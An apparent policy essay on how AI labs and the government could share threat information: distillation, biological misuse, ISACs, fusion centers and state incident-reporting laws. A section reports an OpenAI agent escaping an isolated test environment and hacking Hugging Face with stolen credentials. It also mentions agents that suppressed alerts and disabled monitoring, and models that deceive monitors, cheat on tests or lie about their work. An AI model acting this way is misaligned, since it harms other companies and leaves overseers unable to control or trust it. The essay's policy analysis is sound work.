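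Existing sector centers can distribute a public warning quickly. WaterISAC posted a summary of the advisory two days after the agencies published it. But few water utilities have an AI model that someone could copy. The labs also need a smaller group for sharing details of how they catch distillers, because distillers already look for signs of countermeasures.

### Signs of biological and other non-cyber misuse

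When someone asks a model to help make a pathogen, the request usually isn't a cyber threat indicator, even if they trick the model into answering, because it threatens people rather than a computer system. The Act defines security controls as protecting systems and information, and a model's refusal to answer protects the public, so it would be hard for a lab to argue that the trick defeats a security control.

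The Act says agencies may use shared indicators to respond to a specific threat of death, including the use of a weapon of mass destruction. That provision governs what agencies do with indicators they already have, so it doesn't make a conversation about a biological virus an indicator.

If a customer seems about to release a pathogen, the lab can call the FBI under the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act. Most cases would be less clear. Suppose someone spends three months asking about virus genetics, including a few questions that only a student or a terrorist would ask. The lab may not believe the danger requires disclosure "without delay", as the exception requires. The FBI could get a warrant for the conversations, but it wouldn't know they exist.

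The lab could report the general pattern without revealing the customer or the conversations. Officials might then learn that people are trying a new method, but they couldn't use the report to find the customer. The emergency exception covers only disclosures to government, so the lab couldn't use it to show the prompts to a rival lab that the customer might try next.

Hersman (2026) writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that government and industry have no established way to share information about biological misuse. By 2025, AI models had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test Hersman cites. The test measured knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. Officials may know which groups are trying to get the rest, but much of that intelligence is highly classified, so labs have trouble judging which questions should worry them.

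When a lab decides whether to report a suspected plot, an unnecessary report could put an innocent researcher under investigation, while silence about a real plot could leave the lab sharing the blame for many deaths. Experience with indicators gives labs little help with this decision because a typical AIS entry concerns a server or a file rather than a person.

### When a lab's own model is the attacker

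In July 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone telling it to. OpenAI had been testing the agent in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agent got out, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. A week later, it revealed that its models had also compromised accounts on other companies' platforms.

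The 2015 Act doesn't require a human attacker, so OpenAI could have shared the flaw and other technical details with Hugging Face as indicators, with full liability protection for sharing them. But Hugging Face had already detected and disrupted the intrusion when OpenAI got in touch, as House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) noted in a letter to OpenAI. To give an earlier warning, OpenAI would have had to notice what its model was doing, which no sharing law could have ensured. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

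The Act doesn't protect OpenAI from lawsuits over the attack itself. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company, and on November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance. He wants a court to make the company change those practices and give up any profits from them. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

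Bonta's case draws on OpenAI's own publications. In one, the company reported that agents working inside it had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Other labs' lawyers may conclude that publishing less is safer.

Private sharing under the Act might not have protected OpenAI much better. The Act stops governments from using indicators to regulate a company's "lawful" activities, but California says OpenAI broke the law. The state could also have learned about the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI's reports may have made the lawsuit easier to write, but an attack on another company would probably have led to an investigation anyway.

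Models can behave dangerously without attacking another company. If an agent disables the monitoring on a lab's own computers, the lab can fairly argue that this threatens the security of a system. The argument is much weaker if a model only cheats on a test or lies about its work. Other labs may most want to know which training method produced the behavior and which tests missed it. Those details concern how a lab builds its models, so they usually fall outside the Act even when the behavior qualifies.

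Labs might also want to discuss whether to delay similar models. The Act's antitrust exemption doesn't cover exchanging plans for future competition, and an agreement to delay products could lead to a lawsuit even if the labs made it for safety reasons. A lab could instead tell the others what its model did and let each decide what to do.

### How AI labs differ from banks and utilities

The United States has thousands of banks but only a handful of labs that develop the most capable models. The small number of labs makes free-riding easier to notice, since five labs will soon realize that a sixth never contributes, but it also makes anonymity difficult. If an exchange hides a lab's name but describes an unusual ability in a new model, the other labs can probably guess who sent the warning.

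A lab that doesn't take part also leaves a larger gap. Bloomberg's report on the effort against distillation names three participants. xAI is not one of them, but the September advisory lists its Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied. If a distiller moves from Claude to Grok, the three participants may see only that it has stopped using Claude.

Competition discourages labs from sharing some security information. A bank that warns another about malware reveals little about how it makes money, but a lab that explains why its model started deceiving its monitors may reveal a training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The lab also gives rivals an embarrassing story to tell customers.

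The government is also in an unusual position because it buys labs' models, tests them for dangerous abilities and can restrict them. When officials forced Anthropic to take Mythos and Fable 5 offline in June, the company objected that they had done so over a narrow way around the model's safeguards. Hersman calls the dispute a "pickup game", in which the two sides made up the rules as they went along, and says trust is now low.

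The 2015 Act limits regulation based on shared indicators, but officials can learn many of the same facts by testing the model. The Act also does not permit agencies to make a contract depend on whether a company supplies indicators. A lab could still worry that an awkward report will count against it when the Defense Department chooses its next model. Separating the officials who receive reports from those who buy or restrict models would reduce that fear, but the NSA can't easily do this if only a few of its experts understand the models.

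### Updating the Act's definitions

CNAS proposes that Congress expressly protect the sharing of signs of distillation, such as unusual query patterns and coordinated attempts to extract a model's abilities. Daniel and two co-authors point out in their article that the Department of Homeland Security's guidance on the Act didn't mention AI even after an update in November 2025, which leaves companies unsure what the Act covers.

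Privacy advocates could object that a broader definition would let labs send the government more of their customers' conversations. Startups could object that it would help large labs cooperate against competitors. Congress could answer both by protecting the sharing of information about false identities and hidden access routes, but not about customers who merely break the terms of service. It could also require labs to leave out prompts unless others need them to recognize the campaign.

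The timing is harder to solve. Congress has struggled even to renew the current text, and new definitions would give members more to disagree about, so Daniel's proposal to renew the text first and update it later seems sensible. The CNAS article quotes a congressional staffer's estimate that letting the Act expire could reduce threat sharing by 80 to 90 percent. Daniel later said he hadn't seen much change, which suggests the estimate is too high, at least for short lapses. Until Congress updates the text, the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice could add AI examples to their guidance. The examples wouldn't bind a court, but they would show labs how officials read the law.

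Broadening the definition of "cyber threat" would do little about biological misuse, because a definition that covered pathogens would make the term almost meaningless. Congress would need to write a separate rule for when labs may report dangerous customers if there is no immediate emergency.

### Using existing ISACs or building an AI-ISAC

IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's information-sharing center, opposes the Trump administration's plan for a separate AI-ISAC. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a center just for phishing. IT-ISAC's members already discuss AI threats in dedicated forums, and the government can already send it intelligence.

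IT-ISAC has an interest in avoiding a competitor, but its argument against a separate AI center is strong for information about how hackers use AI. A hospital needs to know how a criminal group breaks in, and the health sector's existing center can explain how to respond. A separate AI center might just repeat the warning.

The argument for an AI-ISAC is weaker for distillation and dangerous model behavior, which concern a few labs and the cloud companies that sell their models. An AI-ISAC could give them rules for what members may pass on and staff who understand the technology. But the Frontier Model Forum already does part of this, and the labs, which control it, might be less open in a center led by the Department of Homeland Security. A new center would also need money and experienced staff while CISA is still recovering from its cuts.

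### Creating an AI threat fusion center

Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion center to connect the government with the labs. A fusion center brings together analysts from different organizations to combine what they know. Hersman notes that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has similarly proposed a federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another research group, wants the government to share national security intelligence with labs.

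The NSA's Collaboration Center, where staff compare information about hackers' servers in a secure room, seems the best model for sharing information about biological misuse. An AI lab might see an odd series of questions, while an intelligence agency knows that a particular group has tried to buy laboratory equipment. Neither piece of information means much alone, but analysts with security clearances could compare them in the same way.

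A fusion center wouldn't remove the legal obstacles. Labs would still need permission to share customers' conversations there, and their analysts might be unable to use what they learned on unclassified systems. Civil liberties groups could also reasonably object to intelligence agencies regularly discussing what people ask chatbots. Congress could require a court order before a lab identified a customer, with an exception for emergencies.

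The center would also have to overcome the distrust that followed the Mythos dispute. If labs expect officials to take a model offline after hearing about a weakness, they will send lawyers to the meetings instead of engineers. A published rule on how the government may use labs' reports would probably help more than a new facility.

### Requiring labs to report incidents

Some states require reporting. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but they must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit.

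These laws can cover events that the 2015 Act wasn't designed for. California's SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes deception in a test designed to produce it. Stolen weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death, injury or catastrophic harm. The attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation, and there are no reports that it injured anyone, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it.

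A broader definition would catch more serious cases, but also more harmless ones. Models often cheat on tests, and a state office that received every example could miss a serious one. The deadlines are also too long for warning a victim. Fifteen days after an agent breaks into another company, that company needs help with the investigation rather than a first notice of the break-in. A better rule would require the lab to warn the victim immediately and give the state a fuller account later.

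Labs also have to report to a state that may sue them. California's emergency office and its attorney general are separate, but the case against OpenAI shows how a company's account of its own failures can become evidence. Congress addressed a similar problem in its 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which bars lawsuits based solely on a report. States could copy that rule and still let victims sue for compensation over the incident itself, using other evidence. Labs would then have less to fear from reporting promptly.
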